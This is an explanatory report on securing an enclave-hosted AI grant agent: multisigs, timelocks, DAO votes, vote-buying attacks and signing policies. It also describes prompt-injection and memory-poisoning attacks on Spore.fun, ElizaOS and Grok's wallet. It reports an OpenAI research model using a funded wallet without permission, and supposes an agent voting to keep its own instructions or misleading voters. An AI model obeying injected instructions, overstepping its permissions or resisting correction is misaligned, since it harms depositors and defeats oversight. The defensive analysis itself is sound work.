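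The signers also need a reason not to steal. Four dishonest signers could split the example agent's $10 million for $2.5 million each. Depositors with a lot of their own money in the treasury would make good signers, as would an auditing firm with a reputation to lose. Publishing the signers' names lets other depositors check that the signers are independent, but thieves also learn whom to rob or deceive.

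*Multisig SOP*, a set of rules for signers, instructs them to confirm that the first signer meant to create the transaction and to check that it is reasonable, because an unusual one might mean that somebody is acting under duress. Signers must report a lost or leaked key immediately. Replacing the key involves a video call, but the rules also include a warning about faked video, so the call shouldn't be the only check.

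Rivas and colleagues suggest making transactions easier to read. Safe can run almost any command, and its signers have to interpret a string of technical data. A contract built only to manage the example agent could have a few simple commands, such as adding or removing a hash. A suitable hardware wallet could then show "add hash" followed by the full value, which the signer would compare with her own calculation. They also suggest a service that checks each signed transaction against fixed rules and could raise an alarm if the signers approved anything other than adding 2d84.

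The developer would have to pay for an audit of the custom contract, and a flaw in it could do as much damage as a stolen key. For most groups, it is cheaper to keep Safe and have at least one signer decode every transaction without using Safe's website.

### Making approved changes wait

A timelock is a contract that makes an approved change wait for a fixed time before it takes effect. Suppose the example agent's DstackApp contract belongs to a timelock with a 48-hour delay. The signers approve 2d84 on Monday at noon, and the timelock adds it to a public queue. Nobody can put it into effect before Wednesday at noon. Until then, a depositor can build the new version, read what has changed, and withdraw her money if she doesn't like the changes.

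This only works if she hears about the change in time, has the source code and can withdraw quickly enough. A delay that starts on Friday evening may be over before anyone reads the code. If withdrawals count towards the agent's cap of $50,000 a day, depositors can get out only about $100,000 of the $10 million in 48 hours, so withdrawals need a separate route that the cap doesn't limit.

If the signers realise they have been deceived, they can cancel the change during the delay. The usual timelock contract, OpenZeppelin's TimelockController, has a separate role for cancelling, normally held by whoever proposes changes. In a theft like Bybit's, the thief would control the multisig, and the honest signers couldn't use it to cancel anything. Another account should therefore be able to cancel changes, alongside any emergency-stop role. Whoever holds that account could also block legitimate repairs,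 but couldn't approve code.

BlockSec argues that a timelock would have given Drift a chance to stop the transfer of control. The delay would plausibly have helped, but only if someone had been watching. Some of the thieves' preparations had been visible on the blockchain since 23 March, and Drift doesn't appear to have acted on them. Range's *Inside the Drift Exploit*, a blog post from a security company, reports that Drift used to have such a delay, typically 24 to 72 hours, until the change of 27 March removed it. Depositors should therefore watch for changes to the signers and the delay as well as to the code.

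The same delay holds up urgent repairs. Phala recommends 24 to 72 hours for production and says nobody can skip the wait, even to remove a version with a known security hole. If an attacker is already exploiting the example agent, a 72-hour delay costs up to $150,000, provided a contract outside the agent enforces the daily cap. Without that outside enforcement, the delay could cost the whole $10 million.

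Publishing the repair can help attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw and then have up to 72 hours to exploit it. The developer could keep the source code secret until the new version is running, but the depositors would have nothing to inspect during the delay.

A custom contract could delay new hashes by 72 hours but let removals take effect at once. A faulty copy already running would still keep its key, and the signers could keep the agent offline after a restart by removing every approved version.

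Phala's *Governance Operations* says that replacing a compromised signer also has to wait for the timelock. But in the setup that Phala's deployment guide describes, the timelock owns the KMS contract and the Safe only proposes changes to it. A Safe in that position can normally change its own signers immediately. The group should find out which applies to it before a signer is compromised.

The code from Phala's update procedure expires after 14 days, so a longer delay also outlasts it. The developer can request a new code after the wait, but has to submit exactly the same configuration. Changing even a comment changes the hash, and the signers then have to start again.

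### Phala's governance models

Phala's deployment guide describes three ways to govern a KMS contract, and the owner of a DstackApp contract has the same choices. The guide doesn't cover a multisig without a timelock, which Lit uses. The last column assumes that no other account can approve changes.

| Model | Phala's recommended use | Urgent repair | What a thief needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one key | Development and testing | Seconds | One key |
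| B: timelock only | Simple production setups | After the delay | Control of whoever proposes changes, and nobody cancelling in time |
| C: Safe and timelock | Production | Signatures, then the delay | Enough signers, and nobody cancelling in time |
| Multisig only, as at Lit | Not in the guide | As soon as enough signers approve | Enough signers |

If one person with one key proposes the changes in model B, the chances of theft and loss are the same 5% as in model A. The delay warns depositors but doesn't make the key harder to steal. Model B might be enough for the example agent if a few large depositors check the queue every day and can withdraw quickly.

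Model C protects against more kinds of failure. Several honest signers can stop a dishonest one, and the delay gives everyone another chance to catch a mistake that all the signers make. It is also the slowest, so it needs an outside limit on what the agent can pay while a repair is pending. Lit's signers, by contrast, can repair the service quickly, but users have no guaranteed time to inspect a new version. Lit suggests that customers who want a delay run their own copy and put a timelock on it.

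To check that model C is in place, the depositor should read the owner field again, which should contain the timelock's address, according to Phala's guide. If it contains the Safe's address, the signers can probably approve code without waiting, even if the developer promises a 72-hour delay on its website. She should then check how long the delay is and who can propose, cancel and carry out changes.

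She also has to check whether the shared KMS contract has a delay, because a 72-hour delay on the agent's own contract doesn't apply to it.

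## Control by a DAO vote

A DAO can also own the example agent's DstackApp contract, in which case new code needs a majority of the votes that token holders cast. To set this up, the developer transfers ownership to a timelock that executes the proposals the DAO passes. A new owner has to accept the transfer, so the DAO's first vote may be on whether to take control of the agent.

### One update, from proposal to execution

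Suppose the developer wants the DAO to approve the fix for accented names, which has a hash beginning 2d84. The DAO's rules set a two-day voting delay, a five-day voting period and a two-day timelock.

| Day | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Proposal | Someone with enough tokens submits the exact call to the DstackApp contract: addComposeHash, with the full hash |
| 0–2 | Voting delay | Holders read the new code and, if the rules require it, register their tokens to vote |
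| 2 | Snapshot | The voting contract records how many votes each account has; tokens bought later don't count |
| 2–7 | Voting | Each account votes for or against |
| 7 | Count | The proposal passes if most votes are in favour and enough tokens took part (the quorum) |
| 7–9 | Timelock | The approved call waits in a public queue |
| 9 | Execution | Someone triggers the call, and the timelock adds 2d84 to the list |

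The KMS will release the agent's key to the new version only after day 9. A proposal can usually contain several calls, so the same vote can also remove the old hash, 7f3a. Removing it in a separate vote would take another nine days.

These delays are typical. *SoK: Attacks on DAOs* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024) lists the settings of 26 DAOs. Uniswap, which governs a large cryptocurrency exchange, had a voting delay of 13,140 blocks, a voting period of 40,320 blocks and a two-day timelock. At 12 seconds per block, the three add up to 9.4 days. Several other DAOs had a voting delay of a single block, which gives holders no time to register before the snapshot.

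Phala's one-time update code is valid for 14 days, which is also long enough for the nine days, but not if a week of discussion comes first. The developer can avoid this problem by calculating the hash himself, publishing it for discussion, and requesting the code on the day he makes the proposal.

### The case for a token vote

*Dstack* argues that nobody should be able to change a program except under rules fixed in advance, and names autonomous agents among the programs that most need this protection from their developers. A token vote seems to offer more of this protection than a multisig. A thief who steals three holders' keys gets only their tokens, and a court or an employer would have to pressure hundreds of people. The group also renews itself as holders who lose interest sell their tokens, whereas a multisig has to replace its signers deliberately.

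Token holders also have money at stake. If they approve code that steals the treasury, their tokens will probably lose most of their value, while a multisig signer may risk only their reputation.

That second argument is weaker for the example agent, because its token holders and depositors are different groups. Someone with $1 million in the treasury may own no tokens and so have no vote, even if the largest token holder has deposited nothing. The developer could instead give each depositor votes in proportion to her deposit and cancel them when she withdraws.

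### How many people vote, and who decides

There seems to be no documented case of an enclave agent that is updated by a token vote, so evidence on how well such votes work has to come from other kinds of DAO. Phala lists a DAO as a possible owner of a DstackApp contract but names no agent that has one, and *Dstack* presents such votes as part of a design. The closest example in the interview study by Hu and colleagues is ai16z, an investment fund run by an agent. Its members send the agent recommendations, which may influence its investments, but they don't approve its code. Some less public agent may have a DAO as its owner, and a researcher could look for one because the owner field of every DstackApp contract is public.

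Few tokens are used to vote in the DAOs that people have measured. Across the 26 DAOs in *SoK: Attacks on DAOs*, an average of 5% of all tokens were used in the last five votes before the end of March 2024. One DAO, Curve, raised that average a lot with a turnout of 47%, and the median was about 3%.

Part of the reason is that many DAOs count a token only if its holder has registered it, either by assigning its vote to an account, which can be the holder's own, or by locking the token in a contract. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 large DAOs as they stood on 1 September 2025. Of the 36 that required registration, 32 had fewer than half of their eligible tokens registered. Registered tokens made up 19% of the total at Uniswap and 4% at ENS, which manages names for blockchain accounts.

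The votes that people do cast come from very few accounts. Tchuente's *Monitoring Limits in DAO Governance* (2026) studied 136 DAOs between 2020 and 2022 and found that the three largest voters cast 89% of the votes in the median quarter. *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* (2023) studied 21 voting systems and found that fewer than ten participants controlled each of 17 of them, according to *Evaluating DAO Sustainability and Longevity Through On-Chain Governance Metrics* (2025).

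So the claim that no small group can change the agent is often false. If three accounts can decide every vote, they have the same power as a small multisig, except that nobody chose them and they may be anonymous. They aren't necessarily insiders. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites an analysis of 872 DAOs in which developers, administrators and other insiders had, on average, enough votes to decide alone in only 7.54% of them. Other holders can also vote if someone warns them in time, which is impossible in a multisig.

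Low turnout can also block good updates. *DAO Decentralization* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which half of all tokens vote and the smaller holders favour a proposal by two to one, but a few large holders with 12.6% of all tokens can still defeat it.

Frequent updates may make matters worse. In Tchuente's data, up to about nine proposals a quarter, doubling the number of proposals went with slightly more than twice as many people voting at least once. Beyond that, doubling went with only about 50% more voters. Tchuente warns that this doesn't prove that the proposals caused the change. An agent that needs approval for every corrected typo could easily reach nine proposals a quarter. Attention to each proposal may decline sooner, since the measure counts anyone who voted even once.

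### What a takeover would cost

Suppose the example agent's tokens are worth $20 million, and holders of 5% of them vote. An attacker who buys slightly more than another 5%, worth just over $1 million, can outvote them and approve code that hands over the key to a $10 million treasury.

In general, if the tokens are worth S and a share t of them opposes the attacker, the price of the votes is

    cost = t · S

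At a turnout of 5%, the tokens would have to be worth $200 million in total before buying enough votes to win cost as much as the treasury holds. If the tokens were worth $20 million, buying a win would never cost more than the treasury holds, because an attacker would need just over half of them, or about $10 million, even if every other holder opposed him.

This calculation assumes that the token's price doesn't rise as he buys. On many decentralised exchanges, the number of tokens in a trading pool multiplied by the number of dollars stays constant. If the pool holds 10% of the tokens, worth $2 million, and $2 million in cash, buying half its tokens means doubling its cash. He would pay $2 million, rather than $1 million, for the same votes. In 24 of the 26 DAOs in *SoK: Attacks on DAOs*, too few tokens were available on Uniswap to match the usual number of votes. But an attacker can also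 buy slowly or elsewhere. *Strategic Vote Timing in Online Elections With Public Tallies* (2024) cites research that found that, in 14.8% of the votes studied, more tokens changed hands in the preceding 100 days than the winning side needed.

The calculation also leaves out what the attacker can recover afterwards. If the token lost 36% of its value, he could sell tokens he bought for $1 million for $640,000, so the attack would cost him $360,000. If he borrows the tokens instead, he has to post collateral and pay interest but doesn't lose anything when the price falls.

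Several safeguards change the sum:

| Change to the example | Price of the votes | What the attacker can take |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1 million | $10 million |
| Holders of 20% of the tokens oppose him | $4 million | $10 million |
| A proposal needs 15% of all tokens in favour | $3 million | $10 million |
| Depositors withdraw 80% before the code takes effect | $1 million | $2 million |
| A contract outside the agent enforces the daily cap | $1 million | $50,000 a day |

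The outside cap helps most. The attacker would need 20 days just to recover $1 million, and depositors who have a separate way to withdraw could do so in the meantime. The higher quorum is risky because legitimate updates have to meet it too. If holders never vote more than 5% of the tokens, nobody could update the agent.

Requiring voters to lock their tokens for a year would stop the attacker from selling quickly, but it may also deter honest voters. At Stargate, one of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, holders had locked only about 1% of all tokens. The token contract also needs checking, because whoever can create tokens freely doesn't have to buy votes. In 30 of the 48 DAOs, the rules set no overall limit on creating new tokens.

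Giving votes to depositors instead of token holders wouldn't solve the problem by itself. If the depositors who vote hold 5% of the deposits, an attacker could deposit slightly more than $500,000, outvote them and take the whole treasury, including his own deposit.

Attackers have tried such takeovers. Of the 28 incidents in *SoK: Attacks on DAOs*, 14 involved gaining control of tokens. On 16 November 2023, someone spent ten hours buying tokens of Indexed Finance, a nearly abandoned investment project, and proposed to give himself control of its remaining assets. One of the founders called for votes against the proposal, which narrowly failed. Six days later, someone using another account tried again with more tokens.

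By then the members had made their own proposal, which would have taken effect first and locked up the assets forever. Neither side wanted that, and the second attacker withdrew in exchange for about $10,000. The DAO then handed control to a multisig.

At Synthetify, another inactive project, the attacker first tested whether anyone was watching by making more than 20 meaningless proposals over two months. Nobody else voted on any of them, and he then hid the theft in another proposal.

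### Beanstalk and borrowed votes

On 17 April 2022, an attacker took over Beanstalk, a lending project with its own dollar-linked currency, using votes obtained through a flash loan. A flash loan lets someone borrow a large sum without collateral, but the blockchain cancels the whole transaction unless the loan is repaid within it.

CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* reconstructs the attack:

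1. The attacker bought enough tokens to make a proposal that would transfer Beanstalk's assets to him.
2. He waited 24 hours, the minimum for an emergency decision.
3. He borrowed $1 billion in three dollar-linked currencies, plus smaller amounts of two others.
4. He exchanged the money for tokens that carried votes and deposited them, which gave him more than 78% of the vote.
5. He called a function named emergencyCommit, which carried out any proposal with two thirds of the vote immediately.
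6. He took the assets, repaid the loans and kept about $76 million.

Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) puts the theft at about $77 million of users' assets, not counting Beanstalk's own currency. CertiK gives the total loss as $182 million.

The proposal had been public for a day, but voters could not have read the code it would run. According to *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025), it pointed to the future address of a contract that the attacker had not yet put on the blockchain. *The Vulnerable Nature of Decentralized Governance in DeFi* (2023) reports that he presented the proposal as a donation to Ukraine. He did send $250,000 of the stolen money there.

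The example agent's procedure would stop this attack. A flash loan has to be repaid within its transaction, so the borrowed tokens are gone when the contract takes the snapshot. The timelock also prevents immediate execution. An attacker could still succeed with an ordinary loan lasting several days. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* proposes time-weighted snapshots, which also account for how long someone has held the tokens. If the agent's DAO counted the average balance over 30 days, tokens bought two days before the snapshot would carry one fifteenth of their normal votes, but honest newcomers would also have fewer votes.

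The DAO should be able to use an emergency route like Beanstalk's only to remove code, even though an agent may need urgent repairs.

### Tornado Cash and the code that changed after the vote

Tornado Cash is a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Its DAO votes on a contract's address, and if the proposal passes, the governance contract runs the code at that address with its own full powers. On 20 May 2023, an attacker used this to get the DAO to approve one program and run another.

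He presented his proposal as a copy of one that had already passed, but he had added one function that let him destroy the contract. Composable Security, a company that audits contracts, explains how he replaced the contract.

Ethereum calculates a contract's address in one of two ways. The first uses the creator's address and a counter of how many contracts the creator has made. The second uses the creator's address, a chosen number and the new contract's code. The attacker combined them:

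1. Using the second method, he created a helper contract at an address he could reproduce.
2. The helper used the first method to create the harmless proposal, and the holders voted for its address.
3. After the vote, he destroyed both contracts.
4. He recreated the helper at the same address, which reset its counter.
5. The helper then created a malicious contract. The creator and the counter were the same as before, so the address was too.

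When the governance contract executed the approved proposal, the malicious code gave 10,000 votes to each account he had prepared, although the accounts held no tokens. In total he gave himself 1.2 million votes, according to The Block's *Attacker uses malicious proposal to take over Tornado Cash governance*. Fortune (2023) reports that he took more than $1 million. Blockworks' *Hijacker’s Remorse in Tornado Cash Governance Tussle?* says the token fell by over 36%, the drop used in the calculation above.

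The holders got control back only because the attacker offered to return it. His proposal passed on 26 May with 517,000 votes in favour and none against, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash DAO passes attacker's proposal to hand back control* (2023).

A change to Ethereum in March 2024 prevents contracts from destroying themselves in this way, so the trick no longer works there. But a proposal can still point to an upgradeable proxy whose owner changes the rules after the vote.

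### Why a bare hash is hard to vote on

A code hash is safer in one respect than the address that Tornado Cash's voters approved. A different configuration has a different hash, so nobody can substitute another configuration for 2d84 after the vote. As with a multisig, this protection doesn't cover the values of encrypted settings or images identified only by a label.

The greater danger is that a proposal may misdescribe the code. A proposal to add 2d84 gives voters a 64-character hash and the proposer's description, and the DAO's contract can't check whether the description matches the code. The description could say that the update fixes accented names when the code also prints the private key.

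Checking what a proposal's code does may take a programmer a day or more, which is hard to justify for someone with $2,000 worth of tokens and 0.01% of the votes. It makes more sense for each small holder to leave the work to others, but if they all do, nobody reads the code. The attack on Tornado Cash succeeded even though voters could read the published source code.

Even careful voters depend on the website they vote through. Between April and August 2021, a fault in Tally, a popular voting site, recorded some votes against proposals as votes in favour. *SoK: Attacks on DAOs* found no evidence that the fault changed a result, but voters couldn't correct their votes afterwards.

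The DAO can reduce these risks by rejecting any proposal that lacks a link to an exact version of the source code and a list of changes. Composable Security also suggests external audits of proposals and rewards for anyone who reports a suspicious one. For the example agent, the contract could refuse to open the vote until two named reviewers have confirmed on the blockchain that the source code produces 2d84. The reviewers could then block an update by not confirming it, which would give them some of the power that the DAO was meant to spread.

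### Buying votes through enclaves

An attacker who can pay token holders to vote for him may not need tokens of his own. Some services already rent out votes openly. On Paladin Lending, for example, holders keep their tokens and earn fees by lending their voting power. *SoK: Attacks on DAOs* found that too few votes were on offer on Paladin for an attack. The rentals also appear on the blockchain, so other holders could notice one and respond.

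Secret vote buying used to require trust between the two sides, since the seller might take the money and vote as she pleased, or the buyer might refuse to pay. An enclave removes that need through a method that Sarah Allen, in the talk *Dark DAOs and Private Coordination*, calls key encumbrance. The voter's private key is created inside the enclave and never leaves it. She can use it for ordinary payments, but the program running in the enclave lets the buyer decide certain votes and pays her only if the key is used to vote as agreed. Both sides can check the program through its attestation.

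A Dark DAO is an organisation that buys votes in this way on a large scale. Even its creator may be unable to tell how many people have joined or how much money they have pledged. Austgen and colleagues built a working prototype that used the enclaves of the Oasis blockchain to buy votes in DAOs on Ethereum.

Renting votes could cost very little. In their model, changing a vote costs twice what the outcome is worth to the voter, plus a small amount. A holder with 0.01% of the tokens has almost no chance of affecting the result, so she might sell her vote for very little even if the theft would make her tokens worthless. If holders accepted 2% of their tokens' value, the votes that cost $1 million to buy in the example would cost $20,000 to rent.

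Austgen and colleagues prove, within their model, that the risk of large-scale bribery rises as a DAO becomes more decentralised, which weakens the argument that more voters make the agent safer. They don't consider Dark DAOs a threat to today's DAOs, because a buyer could just approach the few large voters. *SoK: Attacks on DAOs* reported no known active Dark DAO in 2024, though nobody would expect to detect one that worked as intended.

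A DAO could ask each voter for a proof of complete knowledge, which shows that the voter's key has been exposed outside any enclave that restricts it. According to Allen, the most practical way to produce such a proof itself uses an enclave. *Liquefaction* (2024), which describes a system for sharing and renting accounts, warns that existing definitions of coercion-resistant voting don't consider restricted keys. Multisigs have the same problem, because a signer could also rent out a key held in an enclave.

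### When the agent has votes on its own update

An agent can hold the token that governs it. Hu and colleagues describe agents that issue tokens to raise money, and report that supporters want agents to help run DAOs. Suppose the example agent's treasury holds 10% of its tokens, and holders of only 5% of the other tokens vote. If the agent's program can vote with the treasury's tokens, it outvotes the other holders and decides every update alone.

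This makes control circular, because the holders are supposed to decide which code the agent runs, but its current code decides the vote. The developer could write a version that always supports his proposals and then claim that the DAO had approved them. A fraudster could word a grant application so that it tricks the model into voting for malicious code. And if the model tended to vote for keeping its current instructions, the DAO might be unable to correct them.

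Companies avoid a similar conflict by denying votes to shares that the company itself owns. Pahari and colleagues argue that tokens in a DAO's treasury shouldn't carry votes either. They found that ENS had let its treasury's tokens be registered, and that five other DAOs had done the same with tokens that staff or investors had not fully earned.

The simplest safeguard is to keep the tokens in a contract that has no function for registering them to vote. The quorum should then be a share of the remaining tokens, or the other holders will find it harder to reach. The agent could still buy tokens through a new account, so its code should also forbid it to buy the token or vote. Depositors can check for that rule in the measured code, though a later update could remove it.

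Rules about tokens don't cover the other ways the agent can influence a vote. It can pay up to $50,000 a day in grants, and applicants who also hold tokens may vote for whatever they think will keep the money coming. If the DAO has the agent summarise proposals, the agent can mislead voters about its own update. People should write those summaries, and recent grant recipients should declare their grants before they vote.

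### A veto, expert delegates or narrower votes

The DAO can keep token votes and still give someone else a check on the code. Three common arrangements do this at different points:

| Arrangement | Who checks the code | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Veto council | A small group that can cancel a proposal after the vote | The council misses bad code, or blocks a needed repair |
| Delegated reviewers | Experts who vote with other holders' tokens | An attacker bribes or deceives a few of them |
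| Votes on broad parameters only | A multisig, since holders no longer vote on code | The multisig approves bad code |

A veto council is useful because it can act when hardly anyone votes. It might stop the $1 million takeover, and it couldn't approve any code itself. The DAO has to be able to replace the council, or its members could block every update indefinitely, so an attacker with enough votes would try to replace it first. A 30-day wait for any change to the council would give depositors time to withdraw.

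Most holders won't read code, but they can delegate their votes to reviewers. Austgen and colleagues show that delegation tends to spread power more widely when most holders would otherwise not vote. It can also concentrate power, and in three of the DAOs in *SoK: Attacks on DAOs*, one delegate held a majority of the delegated votes. Delegates may be cheaper to bribe than owners because they can vote with tokens they don't own and lose little if the price collapses. However, those who use their real names risk their reputation and possibly prosecution. Delegation also depends on delegates voting, and *The Hidden Shortcomings of (D)AOs* found that many at ENS and Gitcoin didn't.

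Limiting what the holders vote on reduces the damage an attacker could do by capturing a vote. The holders could choose which causes the fund supports and set the daily cap within a fixed range, such as $20,000 to $100,000. They could judge these questions without reading code, and they would vote less often. The drawback is that only the multisig could update the agent, so updates would be subject to all the weaknesses of its signers.

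For the example agent, this last arrangement is probably best. A multisig with a timelock would approve code, and the token holders would vote on the fund's aims and elect the signers. Elections need a long delay too, because someone who spends $1 million on votes could otherwise elect four friends and have them approve the malicious code.

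## Limiting what the agent may sign

The people who approve the example agent's code don't see the individual grants, and an attestation identifies the program but can't show that the model judged an application correctly. If a fraudster words an application so that the model accepts it, the program signs the payment with the agent's key, and the depositor's checks on the code, the key and the contracts still pass.

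A signing policy limits the damage by setting fixed rules on which transactions the agent may sign, such as a daily cap or a list of allowed recipients. Ordinary code applies the rules after the model chooses, so no wording in an application can change them. An instruction to the model, such as "never pay more than $50,000 a day", is not a signing policy, because a cleverly written application might get the model to ignore it.

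### Misusing a key that nobody stole

People at Phala launched the Spore.fun experiment in December 2024. Its agents run in enclaves, issue their own tokens and post on X. For *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed the experiment for four months and interviewed two of its developers. According to the developers, each agent's enclave stores every post that mentions the agent, and these posts influence what the agent writes later. Some users discovered that if they repeated an insult often enough, the agent would repeat it.

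In a more worrying case, a developer told Hu and colleagues that people had flooded an agent's X feed with posts about "Betty's token" until the agent treated the token as its own. The developer called this memory poisoning. Neither study reports a theft, and both rely on what developers said, but an agent that is wrong about what it owns could easily make a wrong payment.

Two other Spore.fun agents, Adam and Eve, started with identical code and the same model. They had different conversations for about two weeks, and then a developer proposed letting the community help design their offspring. Adam posted against the idea and Eve posted in favor of it. Nobody could have predicted this difference from a hash of their code.

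A Princeton University blog post describes a test in which researchers also used false memories to redirect payments, this time on ElizaOS, the framework that Spore.fun used. The attacker sends a message that looks like a system instruction, and the agent stores it. When an honest user later asks for a transfer, the agent follows the stored instruction and sends the money to the attacker. The false memory carried over to another platform and into new sessions.

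On 4 May 2026, an attacker took real money without stealing a key. Grok, the chatbot on X, had a crypto wallet because a payment service called Bankr creates one for every X account that interacts with it. Bankr's software carries out payments that users request in plain language. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) and BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* describe the attack:

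1. The attacker gave Grok's wallet a membership token, which expanded the transfers that Bankr would make from it.
2. He posted a message on X that contained Morse code.
3. Grok decoded the message and replied in plain English, publicly telling Bankr's bot to send the attacker tokens.
4. The bot treated the reply as a valid instruction and sent him 3 billion DRB tokens, worth roughly $155,000 to $200,000.

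The attacker's message is gone, so this reconstruction relies on other posts and the blockchain record. Bankr's developer said 80% of the money was returned. According to BeInCrypto, a group from the token's community says the attacker offered to return it only after the group had identified him.

It isn't always clear whether an attacker deceived an agent or stole its key. Two weeks later, someone broke into 14 Bankr wallets. Bitcoinist's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that the founder of a security firm suspected someone had manipulated the bots again, while one victim suspected the attacker had obtained the private keys. Depositors therefore need rules that also hold against a thief who has a copy of the key.

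An agent can also misuse money when no one is attacking it. In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal research model to update a crypto trading app. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the model failed to get free tokens for testing and then used a funded wallet without permission. The tokens belonged to a test network and had little real value.

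### Three places to enforce the rules

The simplest place to enforce signing limits is the agent's own enclave. The model proposes a payment, and separate code in the same enclave checks it against the rules before using the key. Whoever can approve new code can change these rules or accidentally remove them. An earlier version of Bankr's agent ignored replies from Grok to prevent attacks made through them, but CryptoSlate reports that the developers left this rule out when they rewrote the agent.

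Rules in the agent's enclave hold as long as the attacker deceives only the model. But if he finds a flaw in the program itself, such as in the library that opens applicants' attachments, he may be able to read the private key from memory. He could then sign anything and take the whole $10 million.

A separate signing enclave prevents this by keeping the key away from the model and the applications. In IPTF's pattern, the operator loads a policy on assets, destinations, limits and approvals into this enclave and publishes the policy's hash in a registry. The agent sends an unsigned transaction, and the enclave works out what the transaction would do, checks it against the policy, and either signs or refuses. An attacker who takes over the agent's program can then make only the payments the policy allows. The operator can still change the policy, and whoever approves the signing enclave's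 code can replace the program that applies it.

In dstack, the signing enclave needs its own application ID, because otherwise the agent's program could request the same key from the KMS. The enclave should also refuse to sign data it can't interpret. Some tokens let their owner authorise a withdrawal by signing a message, so an attacker could get the agent to submit such a message disguised as a login request.

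Oasis' *Key Encumbrance & Programmable Policies for Onchain Apps* describes a variant in which an enclave holds the key and a smart contract contains the rules. A bot might get a daily allowance that it can use only for listed tokens and only during working hours. The owner can change or withdraw this access without collecting signatures from a group. Oasis presents that as an advantage over multisigs, but it is a disadvantage for depositors if one person can also raise the allowance. The post describes Oasis' own product and reports no tests.

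The rules can also sit in a smart account, a blockchain account that contract code controls. According to Algithami, a standard called ERC-4337 separates the permission to make a transaction from ownership of a key. The account can accept several keys with different powers. One of them may be a session key, which works only within stated limits and until a set date. For the example agent:

1. The account's owner registers the agent's public key, with its limits and a date 30 days away.
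2. The agent signs a payment request.
3. The contract checks the signature, the date and the rules, and then pays.

A thief with a copy of the agent's key can obtain only what the contract allows. The treasury also stays at the same address if the agent's key changes, so the owner no longer loses the treasury if that key is lost. The owner and anyone who can upgrade the contract can change the rules.

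The contract can check only data on the blockchain, so it can compare amounts but can't evaluate an application. A cap in dollars is simple if the treasury holds a dollar-linked token. Otherwise, the contract needs a source of prices, which an attacker might manipulate. The rules are also public, so a fraudster can see which amounts don't require human review.

Acharya (2025), in *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments*, proposes a wallet contract that can use cryptographic proofs to check a payment against the agent's limits without revealing them. The contract can also require a mandate that the user signed in advance, for example to buy up to three items at $100 each from one seller before a certain date. Acharya supports the design with a written security analysis, not an experiment, and concedes that an agent can still behave badly within its limits.

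| Where the rules are | Who can change them | What an attacker gets by deceiving the model | What he gets by taking over the agent's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own enclave | Whoever approves the agent's code | Payments within the rules | Possibly the key, and with it $10 million |
| A separate signing enclave | Whoever loads its policy or approves its code | Payments within the rules | Payments within the rules |
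| A smart account | The account's owner, or whoever can upgrade the contract | Payments within the rules | Payments within the rules |

For a $10 million treasury, the smart account is the best of the three, because its rules also apply to a stolen key.

### The example agent's policy

The example agent's treasury is in a smart account and consists of a dollar-linked token. The contract enforces five rules:

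1. The account pays out at most $50,000 in any 24 hours.
2. It pays only addresses on a list of approved recipients.
3. A payment of up to $10,000 needs only the agent's signature.
4. A payment above $10,000 needs two of three signatures. The three signers are the agent, a grants officer and a treasurer.
5. The agent can't change the rules or the list. Only a multisig of people can, and adding a recipient or loosening a rule takes 72 hours.

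The first rule uses a moving 24-hour period because a limit that resets at midnight would let the agent pay $50,000 just before midnight and another $50,000 just after.

Under the fourth rule, the fund can still make large payments if one of the two officers is away, but neither officer can make one alone. The two together can pay without the agent, though only within the cap and to approved recipients. But a deceived agent needs only one person's signature to make a large payment.

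The fifth rule would have blocked the first step of the attack on Grok's wallet, in which an outsider expanded the wallet's powers by sending it a token. The multisig should preferably have different members from the multisig that approves the agent's code. A thief would then have to gain control of both groups to install malicious code and remove the limits.

Suppose the agent has paid out $12,000 in the past 24 hours when four more requests arrive:

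| Request | What the contract checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $8,000 to a library on the list | The total would be $20,000, and the agent has signed | Paid |
| $24,000 to a school on the list | The total would be $44,000, but a second signature is missing | Paid after the grants officer reads the application and signs |
| $9,000 to an unlisted address, because someone planted a false memory that the library had moved its account | The address isn't on the list | Refused |
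| $6,000 to a listed charity, whose owner hid instructions to the model in a false application | The total would be $50,000, and the agent has signed | Paid |

The fourth payment is fraudulent but follows every rule. The contract can't detect the fraud because the deception is in the text of the application. If the fraudster controlled several listed charities, he could collect $50,000 a day in payments of $10,000 or less without anyone having to approve them. That would also use up the daily cap, so honest applicants would have to wait.

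The contract could reduce the damage by requiring a second signature, from a person, whenever a recipient's total for the past 30 days goes above $10,000. The fraudster would then need a new listed charity for every further $10,000, or would have to get that person to sign.

### A test with hardware keystores

In August 2026, two researchers at Huawei published an experiment on agents that sign documents. Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, kept the private key in a keystore, a device that signs data without revealing the key. Like a cloud key service, a keystore prevents theft of the key but still signs whatever a deceived agent sends through a valid session. They therefore put four layers of checks in front of it:

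1. Only registered agents can reach the keystore.
2. Each conversation gets a short session, which records the user's exact request and limits the number of signatures.
3. Fixed rules check which tools the agent may use and whether the document is the one the user approved.
4. A second language model, the judge, compares the action with the user's request, and uncertain cases go to a person.

The keystore is the fifth layer, but the third layer's document check provides most of the protection. Before the agent reads anything from outside, the user records the hash of the document to be signed. If the agent later submits a different document, the hashes don't match and the system rejects it.

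The researchers combined three signing tasks with four attacks hidden in material that the agent read. They ran each of the 12 combinations four times on each of three models, both with and without the checks, for 144 runs in each condition. They told the models to follow every instruction they came across, so that the results would reflect the checks rather than the models' own caution.

| Attack | Runs | Success without the checks | Success with all five layers |
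|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a substituted document | 72 | 22.2% | 0% |
| Sign another document first | 36 | 5.6% | 0% |
| Reveal the private key | 36 | 22.2% | 0% |
| All attacks | 144 | 18.1% | 0% |

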